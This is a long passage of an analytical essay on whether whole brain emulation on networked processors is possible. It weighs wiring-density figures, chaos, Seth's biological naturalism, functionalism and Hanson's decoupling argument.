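# Whether the Brain's Dense Wiring and Fragility Rule Out Reproducing It on Networked Processors

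## The argument and what it assumes

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a software model of it that behaves essentially as the original did. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found meaningful progress only in small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. At human scale, researchers have done feasibility runs with much simplified neurons on large groups of graphics processors. A serious attempt at a human brain would need hardware of that kind, since even a mouse brain, by the report's estimate, takes one to two terabytes of memory, more than any single graphics processor held in 2025. Such hardware is usually called a cluster, a set of separate computers, or nodes, that each have their own processors and memory and work on one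 task over a shared network.

According to a familiar objection, no cluster could ever reproduce a mind. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A mind depends on a dense web of connections between the brain's cells.
2. Damage to a few tiny blood vessels can alter someone's personality, so the web tolerates very little error.
3. Networked processors have few links between them, and many signals have to share each link.
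4. Therefore networked processors cannot reproduce a mind.

The cells in question are neurons. Most of them signal by firing spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre (the axon) to synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* defines synapses as both passing signals on and storing information, which is part of why people who worry about copying a brain worry about its connections in particular. The second premise is based on small vessel disease, damage to the brain's smallest blood vessels that causes small strokes and injures the long-range fibres.

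### Where people make the argument

The argument circulates in conversation and comment threads and has no canonical text. People usually make only half of it at a time.

Robert C. Martin, a software engineer who blogs as Uncle Bob, gives one version of the wiring half of the argument in *The Brain Problem* (2017). He asks readers to picture a machine of over 100 billion components whose links are "physical and dedicated – they aren't on a buss". (A bus is a shared channel on which components take turns.) He compares this machine with the internet, which connects a few hundred million weak processors, and only indirectly. He calls it absurd to think that the internet could process the information of one brain, and he expects no artificial sentience "any time soon".

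That conclusion is weaker than the one in the list, because Martin is judging the hardware of 2017 and doesn't rule out a better network. He also doesn't mention strokes or fragility. Much of his case isn't about wiring. He rates the raw processing power of a single cell above that of a modern laptop, and he counts virtually every molecule in the brain as an active component. If he is right about that, even a cluster with perfect wiring would fall short; otherwise, the argument depends on the wiring alone.

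People who accept the wiring premise don't always accept the fragility premise. One participant in *Is there a credible argument that computers cannot replicate the human brain?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, has a hunch that networks of neurons are so much denser than transistor circuits that an equivalent computer might have to be the size of a continent. But the same participant believes roughly the opposite of the fragility premise, citing a magazine article on how neurons misfire all the time and how brains recover from seizures and blows to the head. These views are consistent because density alone doesn't determine whether a network is fragile. A dense network could be fragile because its parts all depend on each other, or robust because signals have many routes around damage.

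### How dense the wiring is

The standard figures for the human brain are about 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, and *Brain Entropy During Aging Through a Free Energy Principle Approach* gives both. Both figures are less certain than their wide use suggests.

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the neuron count to a study of four male brains. He calculated that a sample of four only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion, and he found no clear explanation for the difference. Martin's figure of 100 billion is an even older round number, and Goriely could find no clear source for it.

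With the standard figures the arithmetic is short. Dividing synapses by neurons gives the average number of synapses per neuron:

$$10^{14} \div (8.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 1{,}160$$

Now suppose that every neuron could in principle send signals to every other, and count A-to-B separately from B-to-A. The number of possible links is then about 86 billion squared, or 7.4 × 10²¹. Dividing by the number of synapses gives:

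$$(7.4 \times 10^{21}) \div 10^{14} \approx 74 \text{ million}$$

The brain has about one in 74 million of the links it could have. For a given number of synapses, this figure slightly overestimates the share of linked pairs, because it assumes that every synapse connects a different pair of neurons. *Connectivity concepts in neuronal network modeling* notes that one neuron can form several synapses on the same target. Across Goriely's range for the neuron count, the result varies from one in 37 million to one in 98 million.

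Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole brain, and 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent, for the neocortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) alone. Even the low end of the neocortex estimate is above 100 trillion, so that figure is probably too low for the whole brain. Synapses are also distributed unevenly, so the average of 1,160 per neuron is misleading for the cortex. Some 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and only 16 billion are in the cortex. Dividing the neocortex estimate by 16 billion gives roughly 10,000 synapses per cortical neuron. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* gives about 8,000 for one common type of mouse cortical neuron and an estimate three to four times as high for humans, which would mean 24,000 or more.

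The brain as a whole is sparsely wired. *Is the brain really a small-world network?* assumes 10 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, and estimates that any two neurons have only a one-in-a-million chance of being directly connected.

Wiring density can be checked against an actual count in the fruit fly. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* analyzes a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, with 127,978 neurons and 2,613,129 connections. The analysis excludes pairs of neurons with fewer than five synapses between them.

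| Count | Links per neuron | Share of possible links |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses | 1,160 | 1 in 74 million |
| Human brain, 86 billion neurons, 1,000 trillion synapses | 11,600 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Human cortex, 16 billion neurons, 164 trillion synapses | about 10,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Fruit fly brain, from the connectome | about 20 | 1 in 6,300 |

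By this measure, a fly's brain is far denser than a person's, though the comparison is rough because the human rows count synapses and the fly row counts connected pairs. Possible links grow with the square of the number of neurons, and the contacts each neuron makes don't keep pace. So a human brain can't be hard to copy because everything in it connects to everything else. The number of connections is a more likely reason.

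The brain is sparsely connected as a whole but densely connected locally. In *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons reveals subtype-specific synaptic interactions*, researchers recorded from up to ten neurons at a time in slices of cortex from patients undergoing surgery for epilepsy, making one neuron fire and watching the others for a response. They found 1,419 connections out of a possible 9,834, or about one in seven. A similar experiment, *High-throughput microcircuit analysis of individual human brains through next-generation multineuron patch-clamp*, put the rate at 12.9 to 17.7 per cent. These figures are for neighbouring cells, and the chance of a connection within a local circuit falls off over a few tenths of a millimetre. The first premise is therefore true only if "dense" describes these local connections or simply means "numerous".

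### Four things "reproduce" can mean

The argument's conclusion is that a cluster cannot reproduce a mind, but people mean quite different things by "reproduce". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out graded success criteria for copying a brain, which give four senses of the word.

The least demanding standard is brain-like activity. A model meets it if its parts interact realistically enough to produce activity resembling brain states such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness, even if the model can't perform any tasks.

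Human-level ability is a different target, which requires the model to show the full range of human behaviour and learning or, in a more economic version, to do all the tasks of some job that humans normally do. The model could do this without resembling any particular person.

Copying one particular person asks for that person's characteristic responses, with most of their memories and skills. In the limiting case, people who know the original well couldn't tell which of the two was answering them. (Whether the copy would then *be* the original, or only somebody very like them, is a further question, and Sandberg and Bostrom give it a criterion of its own.)

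Finally there is conscious experience: whether the copy feels anything, and whether it feels what the original would have felt.

It is unclear how far success in one sense brings success in another. Sandberg and Bostrom call the relation between their higher criteria "not obvious", and they leave social roles, consciousness and personal identity out of their analysis. Zanichelli and colleagues also set aside consciousness and the preservation of personality. Careful discussions tend to specify in advance which sense they mean. In *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the interviewer specifies the job-and-social-role sense to keep consciousness and identity out of the conversation.

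*The Importance of Connectivity to Strong AI*, an essay on an internet forum, shows how widely the senses can differ. ThoughtExperiment, an engineer, imagines a network of desktop computers, one for each cell of a brain, modelling every chemical reaction. When shown the Mona Lisa, the network praises the brushwork. ThoughtExperiment accepts that it would behave this way but argues that it would have no unified experience, because no single computer can tell a live signal from a recording of one. If each computer received recordings instead, it would go through exactly the same steps with all its links cut. Like the argument about dense wiring, this one depends on connections, but it doesn't depend on how many there are or how easily they break, and it concerns only experience.

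### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, terms that many writers use interchangeably. They define a *simulation* as a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes of those outputs. An *emulation* matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail.

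A language model trained on somebody's diary can pick up the writer's style and opinions and imitate them convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. Better training on the same text wouldn't close this gap, because the diary holds far less information than anyone would need to determine the state of the writer's brain.

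The distinction goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom, who also state it formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t. One rule, f, takes that state and any input I to the next state, and another rule, g, turns the state into an output O:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the system if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It is also an emulation if F is the same as the system's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

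The relabelling is the part of the definition that matters for clusters, because it allows a voltage in a cell and a number in a computer's memory to count as the same state. The definition has no requirements about wires or materials. It also leaves the level of detail open, so an emulation could meet the definition and still be poor because it is too coarse. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness separately, as something researchers have to measure by comparing a model's predictions with a real brain.

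### The unstated steps

Even with all three premises granted, the conclusion doesn't follow yet. Someone who wants it has to add at least three more claims.

One assumption is that each connection needs its own wire. Martin's contrast between dedicated links and a shared bus counts against a cluster only if every synapse in the brain needs a physical connection in the copy. A synapse could instead be a logical connection, which is stored in memory and served by messages, much as two telephones can reach each other without a private line between them. If logical connections are enough, the number of cables doesn't matter as long as the shared ones can carry the traffic in time. That is a real difficulty, and Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which data can move between processors) as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized models.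 But these bottlenecks are better evidence that a copy would run slowly or can't be built yet than that it is impossible.

The argument also depends on an unstated claim, that sensitivity to damage makes a copy impossible. If small injuries change people, a good copy has to be accurate, but making one may still be possible. For example, a password stops working if a single character changes, yet anyone can copy it perfectly.

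The natural reply is that a password consists of discrete characters, while a brain is, in Martin's word, analog, and no one can record a continuous quantity with perfect precision. This objection has some force. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that stimulating individual neurons can influence a sensory decision, and they note that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so that two copies with minutely different starting states eventually diverge. They conclude that the brain is probably not strictly simulable under their own formal definition, but they offer a softer standard. Brains are noisy, and meaningful brain states survive the noise, so a model whose errors were smaller than that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original might have behaved. Whether anyone can get the errors that low is an open question about biology and measurement. Pointing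 to strokes doesn't settle it, because a stroke kills tissue in one place while an imprecise model is slightly wrong everywhere, and a brain might tolerate one much better than the other.

The argument also assumes that a copy that fails in one sense of "reproduce" fails in all of them. The premise about blood vessels concerns personality, so it bears most directly on copying one particular person. But a patient whose personality changes after a small stroke still has a mind, and may go on talking, working and feeling. A copy with an error of similar size might be a poor likeness of the original but as capable as anyone. ThoughtExperiment's mountain of computers would pass every test of likeness and ability yet still fail, because it would have no experience, and better wiring or greater precision wouldn't change that.

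## The case that so interdependent a brain cannot be copied

Strokes don't explain why a model of a brain couldn't be accurate enough. In a January 2011 blog post, *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee offers an explanation that relies on neither strokes nor the number of wires. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted on a podcast that within a few decades people would scan brains and "port" them to computers.

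### Emulating something nobody designed

Lee starts with emulators, a kind of copying that works. These programs stand in for an old game console so that its games can run on new computers. An emulator reimplements the mathematical model that the console's engineers designed the hardware to follow. It doesn't model the currents in the console's chips, which computers are nowhere near powerful enough to do. Because the engineers' specification defines which details of the machine matter, a programmer can safely ignore the rest, and the copy can be perfect.

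Nobody designed the brain, so it has no specification, and anyone who models it has to guess which physical details matter. Lee expects that those guesses will always leave out something that affects the whole. A model neuron then differs slightly from a real one, that difference affects the neurons it signals to, and across an entire brain the inaccuracies "snowball into large-scale errors", as they do in a long-range weather forecast.

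Lee's standard for an emulation is stricter than the one Zanichelli and colleagues use, because he expects an emulator to behave exactly like the original for as long as anyone runs it. He argues only against the plan to scan a particular brain and run the scan without understanding it. When a commenter brought up machine intelligence in general, he said that if strong AI ever arrives, it will come from understanding the brain at a high level and rebuilding its functions in ordinary software. His argument therefore doesn't rule out human-level ability in a machine, and it doesn't depend on whether a copy would be conscious.

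The contrast between designed and natural things is too sharp, because some natural systems also have the scale separation that design guarantees. Physicists use this term when a system's behaviour at one level follows laws that don't require tracking the levels below. For example, engineers build bridges without knowing quantum mechanics, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). They can ignore the atoms in iron even though nobody designed iron to make that possible.

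An experiment that Seth describes in a footnote gives Lee better support. Adrian Thompson configured programmable chips with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others depended on the room's temperature. The chips were ordinary, but selection had produced circuits that relied on physical properties a logic designer would normally ignore. An emulator that followed only the intended logic would have got those circuits wrong. If selection can do this in a few runs on a digital chip, it could well have done it in brains over hundreds of millions of years. Still, an engineer can measure position and temperature and add them to a model, so although the experiment shows that a missing specification makes omissions likely, it doesn't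 show that they are impossible to repair.

### Forecasting a brain and building one

The weather comparison depends on chaos. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially. If the gap between them is δ₀ at the start, then after a time t it is roughly

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

where λ is the rate at which the system amplifies errors. A forecast stays useful until the gap reaches the largest error anyone can accept, Δ, which happens at about

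$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Because forecast time grows only with the logarithm of precision, measuring the starting state more precisely extends a forecast very little. If errors double every day, a measurement a thousand times finer adds only about ten days. Greater precision therefore would not let anyone predict a chaotic brain far ahead.

Lee's own readers replied first, asking why anyone would need to predict the brain. A commenter called Vilhelm S agreed that a simulated brain would diverge from the original, but he didn't much care what his copy chose for breakfast three months later, as long as it kept enough of his characteristics. Under Lee's follow-up post, *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Joshua Grass described an experiment to distinguish prediction from simulation. Lee's brain would be kept in a jar and fed artificial sensations, while a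 computer ran a scan of it with the same inputs. If the two were in the same state after a year, the computer would have predicted the brain. If their states differed but both still functioned, it would only have simulated the brain, which may be all anyone wanted. Another reader added that the biological Lee probably wouldn't behave identically twice either. Lee answered that he had focused on prediction because Hanson had done so in the interview.

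*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) gives a more technical version of the reply. The dynamics of a chaotic system confine it to an attractor, a limited set of states that it keeps moving through. A digital model can therefore diverge from the exact path of a continuous system and still reproduce its long-run statistics. Climate models, for example, can reproduce the size, speed and formation of hurricanes, and even the eye of the storm, without matching any particular hurricane on any particular date.

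I think this answers the worry about small errors snowballing, but not Lee's worry about omissions. A small error in the starting state leaves the attractor unchanged, whereas an error in the rules can change the attractor itself. A climate model without oceans, for example, would get the climate wrong, not just the weather on a particular day. The equivalent in a copied brain would be a different temperament or a lost memory, which matters much more than a different everyday choice.

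### Protein folding

Readers disliked the weather example, "largely for good reasons," Lee conceded, so he used proteins in the follow-up. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what it can do in a cell. Biologists knew the sequences and much of the chemistry, but Lee wrote that the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes. Computer scientists believe the general problem is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the chains get longer. Lee concluded that even a perfect scan and a full understanding of neurons might not let anyone compute what 100 billion of them do together.

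That forecast held for about ten years, until AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins in a 2020 blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. One of Lee's commenters had already noted that NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and that typical ones may be much easier. Another had pointed out that natural protein folding doesn't solve the hardest cases either.

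But AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape without simulating how the chain folds. It learned to do this from a large archive of measured structures and from comparisons between related sequences. Its success therefore refutes what Lee said about predicting shapes, but reveals little about how much computation it takes to simulate folding. Lee was more guarded about simulation. Discussing Folding@home, a project that spreads such simulations over volunteers' computers, he acknowledged that the calculations for some real proteins might be extremely demanding but not impossible.

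Copying a brain is more like reproducing the process of protein folding than predicting a protein's final shape, because the brain's changing activity is what must be copied. A system that learned a person's behaviour from examples, as AlphaFold learned shapes, would be a simulation in the sense of Zanichelli and colleagues. Like a language model trained on a diary, it would have trouble with memories that were never recorded, but it might still reach human-level ability.

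NP-hardness is probably the wrong obstacle to raise. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape means searching an astronomical number of arrangements, whereas running a brain model means repeatedly computing the next state from the present one. The work in each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts and connections, so the total can be huge without being intractable in Lee's sense.

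### Which details a model can leave out

Hanson replied to Lee that a copy need only reproduce the brain's key signals and how each part transforms them. Lee objected that finding those signals requires the understanding that scanning was supposed to make unnecessary.

About a year earlier, Ari Schulman had asked for that understanding in The New Atlantis, after IBM researchers announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain. He wanted anyone who plans to emulate a brain to answer four questions:

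1. What is the mind's program?
2. In what set of basic instructions is it written?
3. Which structure in the brain carries out those instructions?
4. Which physical properties of the brain are irrelevant to that structure's work?

He explains the last question with two ways of building a simple computer. One stores its symbols as magnetic marks on a tape, the other as colours. Both tapes have colour and magnetic properties, and only the scheme that links symbols to physical states determines which property matters. Nobody has such a scheme for the brain. The cat-brain researchers had in effect assumed one, in which the neuron is the basic unit, only its spikes matter and the program lies in the synapses. Schulman complained that they did not justify leaving out everything else.

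Schulman thinks nobody can say how close a simulation comes to a mind without knowing whether its small errors cancel out as noise or add up, as they can in a computer whose processor fails at a low but regular rate. Defenders of such models often say that small inaccuracies shouldn't matter because brains are noisy and redundant, and Schulman accepts that this may be true.

Schulman's demand is reasonable but includes more than it needs to. He holds that emulation will be possible only when all four questions are answered, yet he also says that a completely accurate model of the brain wouldn't necessarily explain the mind. If so, the model could come before anyone knows the mind's program. The fourth question is harder to avoid. Researchers can work on it by leaving a property out of a model and comparing the result with living tissue. Schulman doesn't predict that they will fail. Replying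 to a physicist in the comments, he called it an open question whether a computer can reproduce a mind. By "mind" he means both intelligence and conscious experience, and he isn't concerned with copying any particular person.

The biologist PZ Myers would answer Schulman's fourth question with "almost none". His Freethought Blogs post, *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, starts from a newspaper article in which the neuroscientist Kenneth Miller explains why a connectome isn't enough. The strength of a synapse changes within thousandths of a second as signals arrive, and over minutes to years as the person learns. Each synapse contains more than 1,000 different proteins, and it may also have to control how changeable it is, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones. Miller compares a map with one fixed strength per connection to a description of air traffic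 that gives only the average number of flights between airports.

Miller's wild guess was that even a brain-sized connectome is centuries away. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that complexity means little unless we also consider the pace of progress, and he saw a very good chance of brain uploads within a century or two. Myers agrees with Miller but adds a problem that better technology might not solve. To copy himself, Myers would need a copy of his own brain, and another brain of equal complexity would be of no use to him. He argues that what makes his brain his includes the arrangement of individual molecules and the concentration of ions in tiny compartments. Someone would have to freeze all of this in an instant, record it, rebuild it and restart it all at once, and he expects physical limits on how precisely anyone can handle molecules. His objection concerns personal identity,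 and he grants that people may someday build something as complicated as a brain.

One of his readers thought this overstated the case, and suggested that the copy need only be as close to you as the person who fell asleep last night is to the person who woke up this morning. Myers replied that last night's brain was just as complex and specific as this morning's, whereas errors in copying wouldn't be coherent in that way. He allowed that a copy with some inaccuracy in the molecular details might be approximately you, in the condition of someone who had just survived a severe electric shock, a fall from a building and a hammer blow to the head.

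Myers is right that random errors differ from a night's natural changes, but he gives no measurement to support his hammer analogy. Some of a person's particular details may matter without all of them mattering. Ion concentrations shift from moment to moment and cells routinely replace their proteins, yet people stay recognisably themselves. Measurements of noise in the cortex are better evidence of how much random error a brain can tolerate than either side's intuition.

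Another commenter, leerudolph, argued that an approximate copy would work only if the brain were structurally stable, a mathematical term meaning that slight changes to the rules it follows would leave its overall behaviour much the same. Some systems with many variables are structurally stable, but a great many aren't, and leerudolph saw no reason to believe that the brain is. The comparison with climate models relies on the same assumption, which neither side tested.

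### What brains do and what they are

Seth's article is a more careful version of the case, and it is mostly about consciousness rather than ability. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence, because intelligence is broadly a matter of what a system does, although some distinctively biological abilities might stay out of reach. He thinks consciousness is different because it isn't primarily about what a system does.

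Seth is arguing against computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is sufficient for consciousness. On that view, the material matters only for whether it can carry out the computations. Ordinary software works this way, since the same program gives the same result on different machines. But with brains, Seth argues, it may not be possible to "separate what they do from what they are".

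One of Seth's examples, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide. Neurons use it as a signal, but it diffuses freely through cell membranes instead of crossing at a synapse. Artificial neurons would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an unmanageable number of places. Seth also cites a study by Chintaluri and Vogels, according to which some spikes, usually treated as signals, also protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds.

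Both examples count against a model made only of synapses and spikes, but they are weaker evidence against more detailed models. A modeller could add a variable for the cell's metabolic state and compute the diffusion of a gas on a grid. The grid might not have to be very fine, because diffusion smooths out small-scale differences, but that would need testing.

Seth's discussion of scale separation turns the general point into something researchers can measure. Let X(t) be the full microscopic state of a brain at time t, and let Y(t) be a coarser summary of it, such as the firing rates of groups of neurons. One way to write the condition he calls informational closure is:

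$$P(Y(t+1) \mid Y(t), X(t)) = P(Y(t+1) \mid Y(t))$$

Closure means that once you know the summary, the microscopic detail doesn't improve your prediction of the next summary. Engineers guarantee this for a working computer. Seth warns that it may be partly or wholly absent in living things, because evolution builds new functions on top of old ones until everything depends on everything else. He doesn't claim that anyone has shown it to be absent at every level. If closure fails for firing rates, a modeller has a reason to go down to synapses or molecules. Copying becomes impossible only if closure fails at every level that a computer can represent well enough.

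Seth also draws on what Geoffrey Hinton named mortal computation. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can outlast any machine it runs on, but keeping every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0 takes constant error correction, which uses energy. Brains use very little energy, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, meaning inseparable from the tissue that performs them. A conventional computer could still simulate such a computation, but Seth points out that it would be performing a different one and that nobody could guarantee an exact match. An inexact match may be good enough for a copy that only has to behave like the original, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks that experience depends on performing that very computation.

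Seth's positive argument begins with predictive processing, a family of theories in which perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the state of the body, and they serve mainly to keep it within the limits of survival. Seth connects them with emotion and the experience of being a self. This self-maintenance continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own components and boundaries, a property biologists call autopoiesis. He finds no level at which self-maintenance gives way to mere information processing. He links these levels using the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how systems keep themselves in existence, though he notes that its larger claims are much debated.

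If Seth is right, a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily made of carbon. He says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

Replies to biological naturalism mostly accept the biology and question what follows from it. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, that most of the properties it explores might not be unique to living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes the related complaint that it often isn't clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters.

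Klatzmann and Doerig turn such complaints into a dilemma. If biology provides no special ability to process information, then a chip could replace part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness, and the patient would behave as before and still report being conscious. A biological naturalist who accepts this premise could insist that the experience had gone, but no experiment could support the claim, because experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on what people report and do. The alternative claim, that biology does provide a special ability, is testable, but its defenders have to show both that machines can't have the ability and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig find proposals that make progress on one or the other, but none that establishes both.

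The dilemma shows that the entanglement of functions and materials proves little by itself, since a brain could be thoroughly entangled in ways that make no difference to experience. It doesn't refute Seth, though. A claim can be true and untestable, as Klatzmann and Doerig admit, and Seth leaves open whether living material matters for what it does or for what it intrinsically is.

### Computation across scales

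The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think that brains compute, but they want to change what computation means, a position they call biological computationalism. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), a summary of their 2025 paper for Research in Estonia, they describe the brain's computation as hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes and continuous changes in voltage and chemistry constantly shape each other. They also call it scale-inseparable, because the algorithm can't be cleanly separated from the material, so changing the material changes the computation. They think the brain works this way because its energy supply is tightly limited.

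Milinkovic and Aru contrast the brain with an ordinary processor in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, a recorded talk given by Milinkovic. A processor's instruction set separates the program from the transistors, so the program can run on different chips. Milinkovic argues that a brain can't have such layers because keeping them independent would take too much energy, and so the same parts work at several scales at once. Some neurons, for instance, pass on a graded voltage instead of spiking. This voltage pools the spikes of many other cells and can carry more information per second than spikes while using less energy. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, produce local spikes of their own and can respond to the order in which signals arrive. The electric field around a group of active neurons also changes how readily their neighbours fire, without any synapse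 between them.

Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* gives an example from the paper that crosses more scales. Protein kinase A, an enzyme inside neurons, takes part in a slow chemical process that works like a running tally of evidence. When the tally is high enough, it sets off a sudden change in the whole network. A model that started at the level of the neuron would show this change but leave out the chemical process that causes it.

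Milinkovic and his colleagues also used a method developed by Lionel Barnett and Seth to estimate how strongly the brain's large-scale activity depends on its small-scale activity. The dependence was stronger in waking people than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Under ketamine it sometimes stayed the same or rose. It was high in wakefulness and in the first, drowsy stage of sleep, and lower in deep sleep.

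Those results fit the idea that consciousness is associated with tight coupling between scales, but two others fit it less well. The dependence was also lower in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, and mostly lower under the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, which produces intense experiences. So it can't simply track whether someone is having an experience, though it might track something narrower, such as normal waking awareness. The measured coupling also varies in strength, which makes it harder to treat inseparability as an all-or-nothing barrier to modelling.

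Like Seth, Milinkovic and Aru are asking about consciousness. They accept that digital systems can become more capable, and they don't suggest that a copy would have to be the same person. They also don't claim that only living tissue can be conscious. Milinkovic calls their conditions "at best necessary", and he thinks new kinds of hardware, perhaps using fluids or electric fields, might meet them. A conventional cluster wouldn't meet them, because it would only approximate the brain's continuous changes, and its steps wouldn't have to happen in the brain's physical time.

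Their critics ask why consciousness should depend on any of this. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) notes that Milinkovic and Aru haven't fully established that the features they describe are part of what consciousness is, rather than accidents of how biology produces it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which sorts objections by how much they would rule out, places the integration of subcellular, neural and system levels among those that challenge computational functionalism without directly ruling out consciousness in a digital system. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) relays a question from the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who asks why this would be true of consciousness when it isn't true of so much else the body does, such as controlling movement.

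Seth has since co-written *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework that makes the disagreement easier to state. It grants that experience depends on how a system is organised and asks how detailed a description of that organisation has to be. Its levels run from outward behaviour, through computation and internal causal structure, to the whole organism and its surroundings. It treats the need for a particular material as a limit on what can realise the organisation at each level, rather than as a separate level. A cluster that matched a brain's behaviour and computations could therefore satisfy some theories but not others, and a finer scan wouldn't settle which theory is right.

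## The case that copying the function is enough

Defenders of brain copying can accept nearly everything that Seth, Milinkovic and Aru report about the brain's chemistry while denying that a copy needs the same chemistry. They think a copy needs parts that affect one another as the brain's parts do, and that these parts can be made of any material that allows this.

### What has to stay the same

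A coin-operated turnstile is a simple example. It has two internal states, and four rules describe everything it does:

| State now | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Coin | Arm releases | Unlocked |
| Locked | Push | Nothing | Locked |
| Unlocked | Push | One person passes | Locked |
| Unlocked | Coin | Nothing (it keeps the coin) | Unlocked |

A steel ratchet, an electronic lock and a guard who remembers whether anyone has paid can all follow these rules. The three are functionally equivalent because their inputs, internal states and outputs depend on one another in the same way. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) extends the idea to systems with many parts in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. To specify a functional organisation, you list the components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which its next state depends on earlier states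 and inputs, without saying what the components are.

An object has many functional organisations, depending on how finely you divide it. At a very coarse level, a brain is two hemispheres that influence each other. Chalmers uses a level fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably sufficient. Two systems that match at that level come close to meeting Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation.

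Multiple realisability is the claim that physically different things can have the same kind of mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the common example of pain. Many philosophers have held that a wide variety of physical states with nothing relevant in common could all be pain.

Some functions limit the choice of materials more than a turnstile's does. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle, a philosopher and critic of the computer model of the mind, compares computers with carburettors. You can make a carburettor of brass or steel, but nobody thinks you can make one out of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. Even the turnstile has to stop people, and a program that follows its four rules can't do that until someone connects it to an arm. How far a brain's functions can be reproduced in other materials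 therefore depends on how many of them consist of following rules and how many consist of producing particular physical effects.

### Hanson's decoupling argument

Where Lee saw no designer to say which details matter, Robin Hanson argued in the Overcoming Bias post *Signal Mappers Decouple* that evolution had done the designer's job. His argument has five steps:

1. A signal processor has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and its outputs.
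2. It is also a physical object that can vary in vastly more ways than that relation involves. It can warm up or shake, for example.
3. If these extra variables disturbed the signals, the relation would break down, so a working signal processor has to keep the two apart. Engineers call this decoupling.
4. Selection shaped brains over millions of years to process signals.
5. A copy therefore needs only the brain's signal variables and the rule by which each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

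Hanson thinks Lee's comparison with forecasting fails because the weather has no such function, so nothing has kept its large patterns separate from its small ones.

In symbols, let s be the signal variables, e all the other physical variables and I the input:

$$s(t+1) = F(s(t), I(t), e(t))$$

Decoupling means that F hardly changes when e does, so a modeller can fix e at a typical value. It doesn't matter if signals affect e. They can heat the tissue by any amount, provided that the heat doesn't alter later signals. Hanson allows one exception for signal processors that use random inputs, which can come from almost any physical source.

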